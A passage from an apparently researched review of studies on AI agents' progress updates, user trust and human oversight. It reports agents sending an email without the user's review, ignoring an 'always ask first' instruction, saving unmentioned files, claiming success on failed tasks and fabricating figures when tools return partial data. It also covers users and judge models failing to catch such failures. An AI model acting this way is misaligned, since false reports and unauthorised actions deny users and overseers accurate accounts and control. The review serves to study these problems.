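People judged the talkative version to be much faster, although both took the same time. On a seven-point scale, they rated its speed 5.19 in the shorter task, compared with 4.10 for the silent version. In the longer task, the ratings were 4.97 and 3.62, so with the longer wait the silent version's rating fell by about half a point and the talkative version's by less than a quarter of a point.

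The updates reduced task load, mainly because people felt less frustrated. The researchers had expected an increase, since each update demands some attention. Ratings of mental demand and time pressure didn't differ significantly. In interviews afterwards, several participants said short updates were easier to follow than one dense answer.

The effect on trust was small. Participants answered three questions on a seven-point scale, and the talkative version averaged about 0.3 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.60), so the true gain could be almost zero or more than half a point. Ratings of reliability and trustworthiness went up, but confidence in the system didn't rise significantly. The published effect size of 0.38 may also be slightly too high. The standard formula for paired ratings, which divides t by the square root of the number of participants, gives 0.31.

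If people with other work pay less attention to a silent machine, silence might bother them less. The updates did improve perceived speed most in the longer task when people had nothing else to do. But participants rated their trust only once per version, after using it both with and without the driving task, so the experiment can't show whether silence reduces trust less when people are busy.

### What the experiment left out

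Kirmayr and colleagues ran the experiment with a prototype that played scripted answers at fixed times, so that every participant had the same experience. The assistant never made a mistake in either version, so the extra trust can't reflect greater reliability. Participants' ratings of how well it detected and handled risks improved more than their ratings of the other two aspects of user experience (*d* = 0.60), although nothing had gone wrong in either version.

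Participants may have had a good reason for that. A driver can object to the wrong Bergheim before setting off only if the assistant says which one it has picked. A talkative assistant may therefore be safer, if the driver is listening and recognises the error. But no error occurred, so the study didn't test whether these participants would have noticed one.

The silent version also gave all its information at once in a long answer, which some people disliked in itself. The researchers considered a third version with only a simple cue such as "working on it", but left it out, partly because earlier studies had already shown that such cues make waits feel shorter. They doubt that a cue alone would be enough, because it shows that a system has received the request but not that it has understood it. Without the third version, however, it is hard to tell how much of the gain in trust came from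 the content of the updates and how much from breaking the silence.

The silences were also short. The silent version began its answer after 18 seconds in the shorter task and 33 in the longer one, and participants stayed in their seats throughout. Kirmayr and colleagues limit their conclusions to agents that take between several seconds and a minute. They expect steady updates from an agent that works for many minutes would overwhelm its user. The online shop's agent works at two in the morning while the owner is asleep, so we can infer little from half-minute pauses about how she will feel when she finds an empty inbox at breakfast.

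All the participants came from one car company, and 60% of them were under 35. The result therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that silence slightly lowers the trust people feel when they wait briefly for an agent that makes no mistakes.

### The case for staying out of the way

The same participants said in interviews that the assistant could give less detail once it had proved reliable. "With more trust, it can say less," one suggested. They expected it to shorten its reports on recurring tasks and to remember earlier choices instead of asking again.

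Participants wanted the assistant to go back to giving details when a request was new or ambiguous, or when a mistake would be serious. Most wanted it to check with them before contacting somebody or sending an email, but many would let it choose a fast-food restaurant by itself. They disagreed about what it should do while they were listening to music or had passengers. Some wanted a single summary at the end, others wanted the updates anyway, and many asked for a way to mute the assistant.

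Kirmayr and colleagues describe the near-silence of the coding tool Cursor as a "stay out of the way" philosophy. Experts may find intermediate steps distracting, and many of those steps are too technical to affect the user's decisions. The researchers also warn that updates may interfere with the user's other work when both require the same sense. In the car, people could watch the road while listening to the assistant, but a programmer has to read both the code and the agent's progress messages.

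Some people also prefer an agent to work when they aren't there. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that start useful work without waiting for a request. In written scenarios, 30 students and professionals chose between kinds of help. They accepted correct, immediate help in 26.7% of cases when it would use up computing resources they needed for another task. They accepted work done during their off hours in 97.8% of cases, even though the result would need correcting the next morning.

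Even when immediate help required only ten minutes of review from the user, participants preferred off-hours work in 64.4% of cases. One participant who disagreed pointed out that a sleeping user can't correct the agent midway if it goes in the wrong direction.

Participants made these choices about imagined situations, and they knew in advance that the overnight work would need correcting, so the errors were visible failures. Someone may gladly accept a draft that she knows needs twenty minutes of correction, but be much less pleased with one that looks finished and contains errors nobody has mentioned.

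If an agent gives fewer updates as it proves reliable, users may miss more of its failures. A good record means that failures are rare, but updates help users catch the ones that still happen, including mistakes the agent itself has missed. Suppose an agent fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, and its updates allow the user to catch 30 of those failures, leaving 20 hidden. If the agent stops giving updates because of its good record and has no other way to report trouble, all 50 stay hidden, although the agent is no worse than before. By then the user probably trusts it more and checks it less.

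Kirmayr and colleagues write that an agent must return to giving more detail when it becomes less reliable. But somebody has to notice the change first, and the updates were one way to do that. Participants also suggested giving more detail for high-stakes or unfamiliar requests, which avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's record. An agent can usually tell when it is about to send an email. Recognising an ambiguous request is harder because, as the researchers note, language models are still poor at judging their own confidence.

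### Acting without asking

An agent can also work quietly by acting without first showing the user what it will do. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can handle files and send messages. They used it to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a two-day schedule and check which version of an assignment to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

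In the email task, the agent sent the message without showing it to the student first. Trust averaged 3.10 in this task and between 3.80 and 3.95 in the others. Students' wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65, compared with 2.85 or less in the other tasks. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a review.

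High stakes alone don't explain the drop. The researchers designed the assignment check to have the highest stakes of any task, but trust there still averaged 3.80. In that task, the agent only identified a file, which the student could check before submitting anything, whereas an email can't be taken back once it has reached a professor.

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction delegation regret, in which users accept that the agent did the job competently but regret that it acted without their permission. The ratings only partly support this, because students also rated the email task the least successful, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others. Some of the lost trust may therefore reflect the quality of the email. The study also had no comparison group that saw the email before it was sent, so it can't show how much trust a preview would have preserved.

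In the scheduling task, the agent saved the schedule as a file in the student's folder, and eight of the 20 students wrote that this had surprised them. One complained that the agent had "failed to mention" the file. The file did no harm, but it gave the students useful evidence that the agent did not always report everything it did.

Oh and colleagues examined how such lapses affect trust over time. Participants read logs of a simulated week and rated, at three points, how much they would trust the agent if they were the user. In one log, a language student tells the agent to always ask before adding a review session or a reminder. The agent asks on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session and a reminder without asking and reports this afterward. The slot is free and both entries are correct.

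Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had respected the user's wishes stopped doing so, and rose by an average of 1.27 points when an agent that had ignored them began to comply. In logs where the agent complied, lapsed and complied again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the last action as appropriate (4.71). The survey reminded participants of their earlier ratings, which may have influenced how much they changed them.

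Asking too often also reduced trust. One participant stopped trusting an agent that asked for approval twice more after the user had told it not to. But people forgave needless questions more readily than unauthorised actions. When the user had required approval, participants chose an agent that asked first but did flawed work over one that acted alone and did perfect work in 68.3% of comparisons. When the user had delegated everything, they chose an agent that went ahead as instructed but did flawed work over one that asked needlessly and did perfect work in only 15.0% of comparisons.

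How people judge a quiet agent therefore depends heavily on what they have asked it to do. Agents aren't yet good at matching the degree of independence a user wants. In simulations by Oh and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so in 52.4% of cases, and the other models did so in between 39% and 51%.

Both studies measured feelings and stated preferences, although Pochampally's students used a real agent. Neither measured whether trust matched the agent's reliability. In the study with simulated logs, some of the loss of trust was surely justified, because the agent had disobeyed an explicit instruction. Even though the calendar entries were correct, a user could reasonably worry that it would disobey other instructions.

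### Raising trust and calibrating it

Updates can raise trust without making it more accurate. To tell the two effects apart, researchers would need to test a reliable agent and an unreliable one, each with and without updates. The table uses invented trust ratings on a seven-point scale to show two ways such an experiment could turn out.

| | Reliable agent | Unreliable agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
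| Silent | 4.7 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| With updates that only raise trust | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| With updates that calibrate trust | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

In both cases, updates raise trust in the reliable agent by 0.3 points, about as much as in the in-car experiment. They help people tell the reliable agent from the unreliable one only in the bottom row. The in-car experiment had no unreliable assistant, so its result is consistent with either row.

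Whether an update helps users calibrate their trust depends on its content. The driver learns almost nothing about how the job is going from "I am checking your battery", because the message is the same whether or not the check works. The contact's name and address are more useful, because the driver may know where Mr Bergheim lives and notice if the address is wrong. Likewise, the shop owner would learn little from a message that the agent is processing refunds, but from a list of the amounts she could see that the agent has forgotten the restocking fee.

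*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) directly measured how accurate users' trust was. In the study, 248 people worked with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model than those behind current agents. For each of six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying off a credit card, the agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither.

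The researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan, and later its execution, to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted correct work or distrusted flawed work. The agent's original plans were correct in three of the six tasks, so someone who trusted every one without reading it would have been right half the time.

Involvement helped people fix flawed plans and wrong actions, which improved the results, but it didn't calibrate their trust. It also made the work more demanding, left people less confident in their decisions, and made the plans worse in some tasks. He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Showing users a flawed plan won't help them spot its flaws if it looks as sensible as a good one.

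This experiment gives a reason to doubt that people judge an agent more accurately just because they see more of its work. It doesn't contradict the finding that updates raise trust during a wait, because it compared degrees of involvement.

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about involving users. They built Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses when it changes data or formulas or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees an explanation and the underlying formula, and can ask questions or correct the step before the agent continues. A preliminary study with eight people had shown that too many small steps disrupted their work, while steps that combined too many operations were hard to check.

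Sixteen people then used both Pista and an ordinary agent of similar ability. With Pista, they caught errors that, according to the researchers, they would have missed when reviewing the finished spreadsheet. They also understood the task better and felt that the result was partly their own. This is evidence about behaviour as well as feelings, but people who catch more errors don't necessarily trust the agent's work the right amount. They might correct several mistakes and then trust the rest of the spreadsheet too much, perhaps because they helped to make it.

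The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, people who took part in the work corrected mistakes the agent had made. He and colleagues also checked whether people's trust matched the outcome, and found that taking part hadn't made their trust more accurate.

Users may also prefer designs that help them less. Sabouri and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think before accepting an AI system's answer reduced overreliance, but people preferred less demanding systems with which they performed worse. A developer who tunes an agent's messages for user satisfaction or reported trust could therefore produce updates that people like but that don't help them tell a good run from a bad one.

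## Do people notice when an agent's work is wrong and nothing says so?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice an agent's bad work, which trust ratings don't measure. They gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes wrote defective code. Some of the defects passed every check the participants had to run.

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some said they deliberately checked less when a task was unimportant or when the AI had been doing well. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking, usually because something had gone visibly wrong. One recalled an AI citing an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". If people look closely only after a visible failure, they will probably miss failures that never become visible.

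### An agent with planted defects

Each participant used the agent to write six short Python functions that a gym's booking software might need, such as totalling members' charges or merging overlapping class times. The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. Each function had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it in. Participants couldn't see what the checks contained, but the researchers told them at the start that they covered only basic functionality.

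In two of the six tasks, the first version of the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement or failed on certain inputs but still passed the checks. In the remaining two, it had a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment explained what was wrong. The first version was therefore correct in only half of the tasks where the checks passed, compared with a third of all the tasks.

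Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). They resolved 10 of 36 (27.8%) in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. They readily identified the visible failures, but those defects were also cruder. In the billing task, for example, the visibly defective function returned an empty result.

Better programmers caught more silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7% of them, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often handed multi-step tasks to an AI agent were not detectably better at catching its mistakes than people who seldom did.

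### Where checking broke down

Most participants did more than the required checks, so neglect explains few of the errors they missed. The researchers traced each of the 71 cases through the steps that usually led to a fix.

| Step | Both rounds (71 cases) | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made some extra check | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Tested a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
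| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 | 10 | 18 |

The largest loss came between the first two steps. In 23 cases, the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for.

The billing task shows why such a check can miss an error. The function had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations and ignored them too. If a member has an approved charge of $60 and a refund of $60, the total should be zero, but this code gives $60. Any example without a refund comes out right, including one with a cancelled charge. To find the error, somebody has to test a refund or read the code that handles refunds. Similarly, checking that every refund went out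 would not reveal that the shop owner's agent forgot the restocking fee.

Participants tested a relevant risk in 40 cases. In five of these, the risk was unrelated to the actual defect. In another five, the participant's test produced evidence of the defect, but the participant didn't see what it meant. In the other 30, participants recognised the defect, and they fixed it in 26. They resolved two more defects without a targeted test, for a total of 28.

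Interviews after the tasks fit this pattern. One participant assumed the solution was correct because the test cases and required checks passed. Another asked the agent to write tests and then ran them, which helps only if the tests cover the requirement the agent got wrong. A third noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the function ignored capitalization, so they tested that and saw the function fail.

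Participants checked better in the second round, though not more often. In the first round, they missed what the evidence meant in 4 of the 15 cases where they had produced it, compared with 1 of 20 in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. One participant, who had thought all three were fine, said that learning of a failure made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Practice may also have helped. Users of deployed agents seldom find out which silent failures they missed, so the first-round figure of 28% is probably the better guide to how they perform.

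The average also depends heavily on which six defects the researchers planted. Nine of 12 participants resolved the billing defect, but only one of 12 resolved the defect in the function that merged overlapping class times. That function also wrongly merged back-to-back classes, which a test would reveal only if one class ended exactly when the next began. Resolution rates for the other four defects ranged from 25% to 50%.

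The counts of each step are less certain than the counts of resolved defects because the researchers inferred what participants were testing from their messages, test code and other recorded actions. Two coders agreed on 75% of a sample. A participant who read the code carefully without typing may have left little record of it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that they need to assess an agent's actions while it works. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Every planted defect was in the finished code, where a participant could have found it. Watching the agent write the billing function would have helped only a participant who thought about refunds. Supervising an agent as it works matters more when it sends emails or deletes files, because a later review can't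 prevent the damage.

### Confident about defective work

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. Of the 43 silent defects they missed, 34 were in solutions they rated 4 or 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had resolved the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not. In the class-times task, where only one person in 12 resolved the defect, confidence averaged 4.08.

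Some of this confidence was understandable. People used to agents whose code mostly works would not expect two out of three first versions to be defective. Skipping a check can also be sensible when little is at stake, as Moray and Inagaki's objection to the complacency experiments implies, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant for much effort. But someone who skips a check for that reason should remain unsure of the result, and most of these participants were confident in it.

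Participants' confidence barely changed after they saw the results between the rounds. On tasks with silent defects, it averaged 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their confidence fit their performance better in the second round only because they resolved nearly twice as many defects.

People judged their own effort more accurately than their success. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions averaged 4.14 for silent defects they resolved and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Participants who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not spend more time or run more tests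 than the rest.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference must be time spent fixing the defect. They weren't typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they resolved it, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Keystrokes would therefore have been a poor measure of their attention. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably showed who would catch a defect.

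### The effect of a visible failure

The person whose AI had invented an article became more careful afterwards. The experiment weakly suggests that this kind of alertness fades quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one task with correct code came in between.

The second figure comes from 11 tasks done by only six people, and two more successes would have raised it to 27%. The difference between the groups was barely significant (*p* = 0.046), though it remained significant when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

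Participants showed no overall benefit from having seen a visible failure. They resolved 38.9% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. (The two groups in the previous comparison total 13 of 35, or 37%, so the published counts differ by one task.) The before-and-after comparison is less clear because everyone had already seen a visible failure by the second round.

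If alertness does fade this fast, an agent that rarely fails visibly gives its users few reminders to look for silent failures. To test this, researchers would need more participants and longer runs of correct work between failures.

### How closely people watch agents at work

Participants in the experiment sat in front of the agent with nothing else to do. At work, people decide for themselves how much to watch, and they may care more about a real project than about a planted bug. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents in their jobs, most of them daily.

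The developers did much of their supervising before the agent began. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions it must not take, agreed a plan with it and divided large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most never set out to read its reasoning, and those who looked at the record of its actions only glanced at it. The researchers suspect that the small tasks finished so quickly that a final review seemed enough. Stepping in was also frustrating. One developer found that an agent seldom recovered when redirected, so stopping it, rewriting the prompt and starting again was easier.

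Some developers noticed when a run took unusually long or a conversation went on for too many turns, and saw this as a sign that the agent had lost track of the task. A long silence worried them because they knew roughly how long the work should take.

They did most of their checking after the agent had finished, and they took shortcuts there too. Some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, an assumption that often failed in the experiment with planted defects. They had reason to limit their checking, because agents produced a lot of code, reading somebody else's code was slower than reading one's own, and every correction could change other parts of the program and require another full review. Their care also varied with the work. One developer approved every line of code that would join a larger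 system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable than they are now. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and somewhat broader. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners, conducted between June and August 2026, and on a survey based on their answers, which 115 people completed.

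In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary, 52.3% said they checked the result at the end, and 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, so the same person may watch one task closely and ignore another. The 69.2% may be consistent with the earlier finding that developers rarely watched, because people who step in "when necessary" may do so only after something catches their eye.

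About 70% of respondents also said they supervised important or risky work more closely, and 31.8% said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably. Time pressure could outweigh both considerations. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something, generating the code without reading it, testing that it worked and shipping it.

Although 73.0% of these practitioners believed that they fully understood what their agents did, 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents had taken the actions they claimed. One interviewee stepped in whenever an agent claimed to have done something but showed no changes. That habit would protect a user against some false reports of success.

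In the survey, 73.9% of respondents said they reviewed an agent's changes by hand, but this can't show how well they checked. In the experiment with planted defects, participants made some extra check in 92% of cases but resolved only 39% of the defects. Survey respondents who honestly report reviewing an agent's work may be rerunning an example that can't reveal the error.

Some users look mainly at the agent's closing message, which covers little of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared closing messages with the recorded actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model reconstructing the types of action from the message alone recovered roughly a fifth of the record.

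These figures show how little of the process a user can check by reading the message, but they aren't evidence that the agents hid anything important, because a good summary should leave out routine steps. The share was about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so users can't tell a bad run by how much its report leaves out.

Showing users the full record of an agent's actions does not easily solve the problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which people found basic records cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

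### Approving more and interrupting more

Usage records avoid the weaknesses of self-report. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the agent asked permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

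More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between the user's message and the moment it stops.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise. It suggests that new users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On its own, the increase in automatic approval would look like growing complacency.

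If new users examine each request carefully, switching to automatic approval removes a real safeguard. *Anthropic's Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

The company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The command was on the screen and the tester had to respond to it, so these errors were not silent. Given the low refusal rates, many users who switch to automatic approval may be giving up a check they had already stopped making properly.

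The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. In August 2026, the company began making an automatic mode the default for several kinds of subscription. A separate classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. Under that default, a high rate of automatic approval is much weaker evidence of how much users have chosen to trust the agent.

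The interruptions are weaker evidence of good supervision than they first appear. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A user can usually see that an agent is stuck or going in the wrong direction, but has no such reason to interrupt one that ignores refunds while every check passes. People could therefore get quicker at correcting visible problems and still miss as many silent failures.

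Experience may not cause the interruptions, either. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step. The users in these comparisons all signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

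Most turns were also short, with a median of about 45 seconds, so the user was probably often still at the screen. Even at the peak in January 2026, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. We can learn little from interruptions during short turns about someone who leaves an agent running overnight.

Less supervision can be justified if the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. It may have missed some of the same errors as the users and so counted failed tasks as successes.

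The records therefore show that experienced users supervise differently, but not whether they supervise better or worse. Answering that would require comparing how many errors new and experienced users catch. The closest evidence is the experiment with planted defects, which found no significant difference between frequent and occasional users of agents in how many silent defects they caught. With 36 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

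## How often do agents fail without saying so, and why?

Overlooking silent failures does little harm if agents rarely produce them. To measure how often they do, researchers have mostly used benchmarks, sets of test tasks whose results software can check. On these tasks, the share of failures that end in a claim of success ranges from 3% to more than 75%, depending on the agent, the kind of task and which failures the researchers count.

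### False reports of success to customers

Advani counted false successes in 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a phone company. The runs came from eight models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-5 and two versions of Qwen.

After each run, the benchmark's software compares the company's final records with those the task should have produced. A run passes only if the two match, whatever the agent told the customer. By this test, 1,730 runs failed.

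Advani then searched the agent's last message in each failure for claims of success, such as "successfully" or "all set", and for admissions of failure, such as "unable to" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 ended with a claim and no admission, and 753 ended with an admission and no claim. The other 361 ended with both or neither.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | Failures that ended in a claim of success | Apparent successes that were false |
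|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 7% |

The last column is the one that matters to a user who sees only the closing message. Its figures come from Advani's counts and assume that every true success ended with a claim of success. On that assumption, 616 of the 8,762 apparent successes across all domains were false, or about one in 14. If some true successes ended without a claim, a larger share of the claims was false. If the user also took the 361 unclear endings as successes, about 11% of her apparent successes were false.

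The counts also give rough values for *a*, the chance that a failure produces a notice. If a notice must be a clear admission, *a* was 0.79 in telecom, 0.38 for the airline and 0.28 in retail. When the airline agent failed, a customer who expected it to admit the failure would have been wrong more often than right.

Telecom had just 15 false successes, and it is the domain where the simulated customer could check the agent's work. That may not be the only reason for the low number, because telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways, and agents failed at them only half as often.

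The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model. It was 13% for GPT-5.2, about 30% to 35% for the two Claude models, about 40% to 50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. A model with a low share may still fail often, but when it does, it more often reports the failure or leaves the outcome unclear.

Sorting messages by their wording is crude, so Advani had people read 200 of the failed runs. They agreed with the automatic label in 91.5% of cases, but the sample left out the unclear endings. The method could also count a truthful message as a false success. If an agent issued a refund correctly, forgot to change the customer's address and truthfully reported the refund, the run would have failed and the message would have claimed that something was done. The forgotten address would still be a silent failure for the customer.

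Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found that on an earlier version of the benchmark, agents broke a procedure in 27% to 78% of the runs scored as successes, for instance by skipping a required policy check. The final records were right, so neither the benchmark nor Advani's count treats these runs as failures.

### Why the AppWorld figure is so high

On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, Advani found that 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%) had the status "success", while the other 454 had the status "fail". These counts exclude runs without a status and the two agent designs that always wrote "success". The runs came from GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all much older than the models in the customer-service runs.

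The share of failures that were false successes depends considerably on which runs are excluded. The 76% figure leaves out 1,042 runs from the two remaining designs that stopped without a status. If all of those runs failed, the share falls to 49%. Users would probably have noticed that these runs stopped, so any estimate of how often failures are visible should include them.

A "success" status misleads users who rely on it more often than either percentage suggests. The two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those entries were false, so only 29% were correct. These agents failed at most tasks, and even an agent that reports many of its failures will make mostly false claims of success if it rarely succeeds.

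AppWorld nevertheless has an advantage over the customer-service data, because its agents wrote their status to a database and Advani didn't have to interpret their wording.

### Why other language models miss false success

A company that can't check its records after every run might have a second language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried this with five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on about 300 of the customer-service runs.

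He measured their performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The judge scores each run on how likely it is to have failed. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1.

No judge scored above 0.64 with any of the instructions Advani tried, which included a checklist and a request to go through the run turn by turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that score when Advani removed the agent's closing message, and scored 0.58 with the message included. Adding the benchmark's task specification, with a list of the actions the agent should have taken, raised the 0.58 only to 0.63.

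Judges treated confident language as proof of success. Advani compared their scores for false successes with their scores for honest failures. An accurate judge should have rated the two about equally, since both kinds of run had failed. Instead, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, which means the judges usually scored an honest failure, such as admitting that a refund couldn't be issued, lower than a false success, such as confirming a refund that was never issued.

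Advani reports that judges also failed on AppWorld, with a best score of 0.54, but this is weaker evidence. The judges' test set there contained only false successes and honest failures. A judge that correctly recognised every run as a failure would have had no reason to score one group above the other, so its own score would have been near 0.5.

The customer-service transcripts contain usable clues to false success. Advani trained a simple statistical classifier on their word patterns, and it scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data, although it did worse when he moved it between the airline and the retailer. He reports that if each method flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%.

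That comparison exaggerates the difference. The published figures are consistent only if about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. If 45% of the runs are false successes, a judge that flags a tenth of the runs can catch at most 22% of them, even if every flag is correct. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, so it is the fairer comparison, and the classifier still scores higher on it.

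The judges were also older models that were given only a transcript. A newer judge might do better, and the task would be much easier for one that could look up the refund in the database.

### Tool errors that look like answers

Agents depend on tools to learn what has happened, so a faulty tool can mislead an agent, which may then mislead the user. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke agents' tools to see how the agents would respond. Their 30 tasks involved real files, databases and a local web server. Each of the 2,100 runs included one of nine faults, such as a refused permission, a timeout, a locked database or a result with some of the data missing.

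In one task, the agent had to add up a company's revenue but received only half the rows. It reported a total of 32,000.00, when the correct figure was 48,750. The researchers call this fabrication, meaning the agent asserts a wrong or unsupported value as fact. They contrast it with honest failure, in which the agent reports that the data is unavailable or gives no result.

The last column of the table shows how many of the agent's stated results were fabricated, leaving out the honest failures.

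| Agent's model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated share of stated results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 23% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated answers more than three times as often. When Haiku failed, it was slightly more likely to invent an answer than to admit the failure. A user who compared only how often the two were correct would have missed the difference in fabrication, which is more important.

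Claude Opus 5.5 graded the final answers. It had the correct answer for each task and only had to compare, so the poor performance of Advani's judges is less of a concern here. When Kaynar and colleagues had two other models grade a sample of the runs the same way, they agreed on 94% of them.

How often agents fabricated depended heavily on the kind of fault. They did so in 38.3% of runs where the tool returned partial data, 15.3% where permission was refused and 6.1% where the database was locked. To test whether the content of the tool's reply was responsible, the researchers broke the same tool at the same point and varied only what it returned. Partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, a valid but empty result in 19.8% and an explicit refusal in 16.0%. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a refusal, but the smallest Llama model's rate fell only from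 37% to 33%.

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion. The agent accepts bad data the first time it appears and bases an answer on it. In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the request at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication.

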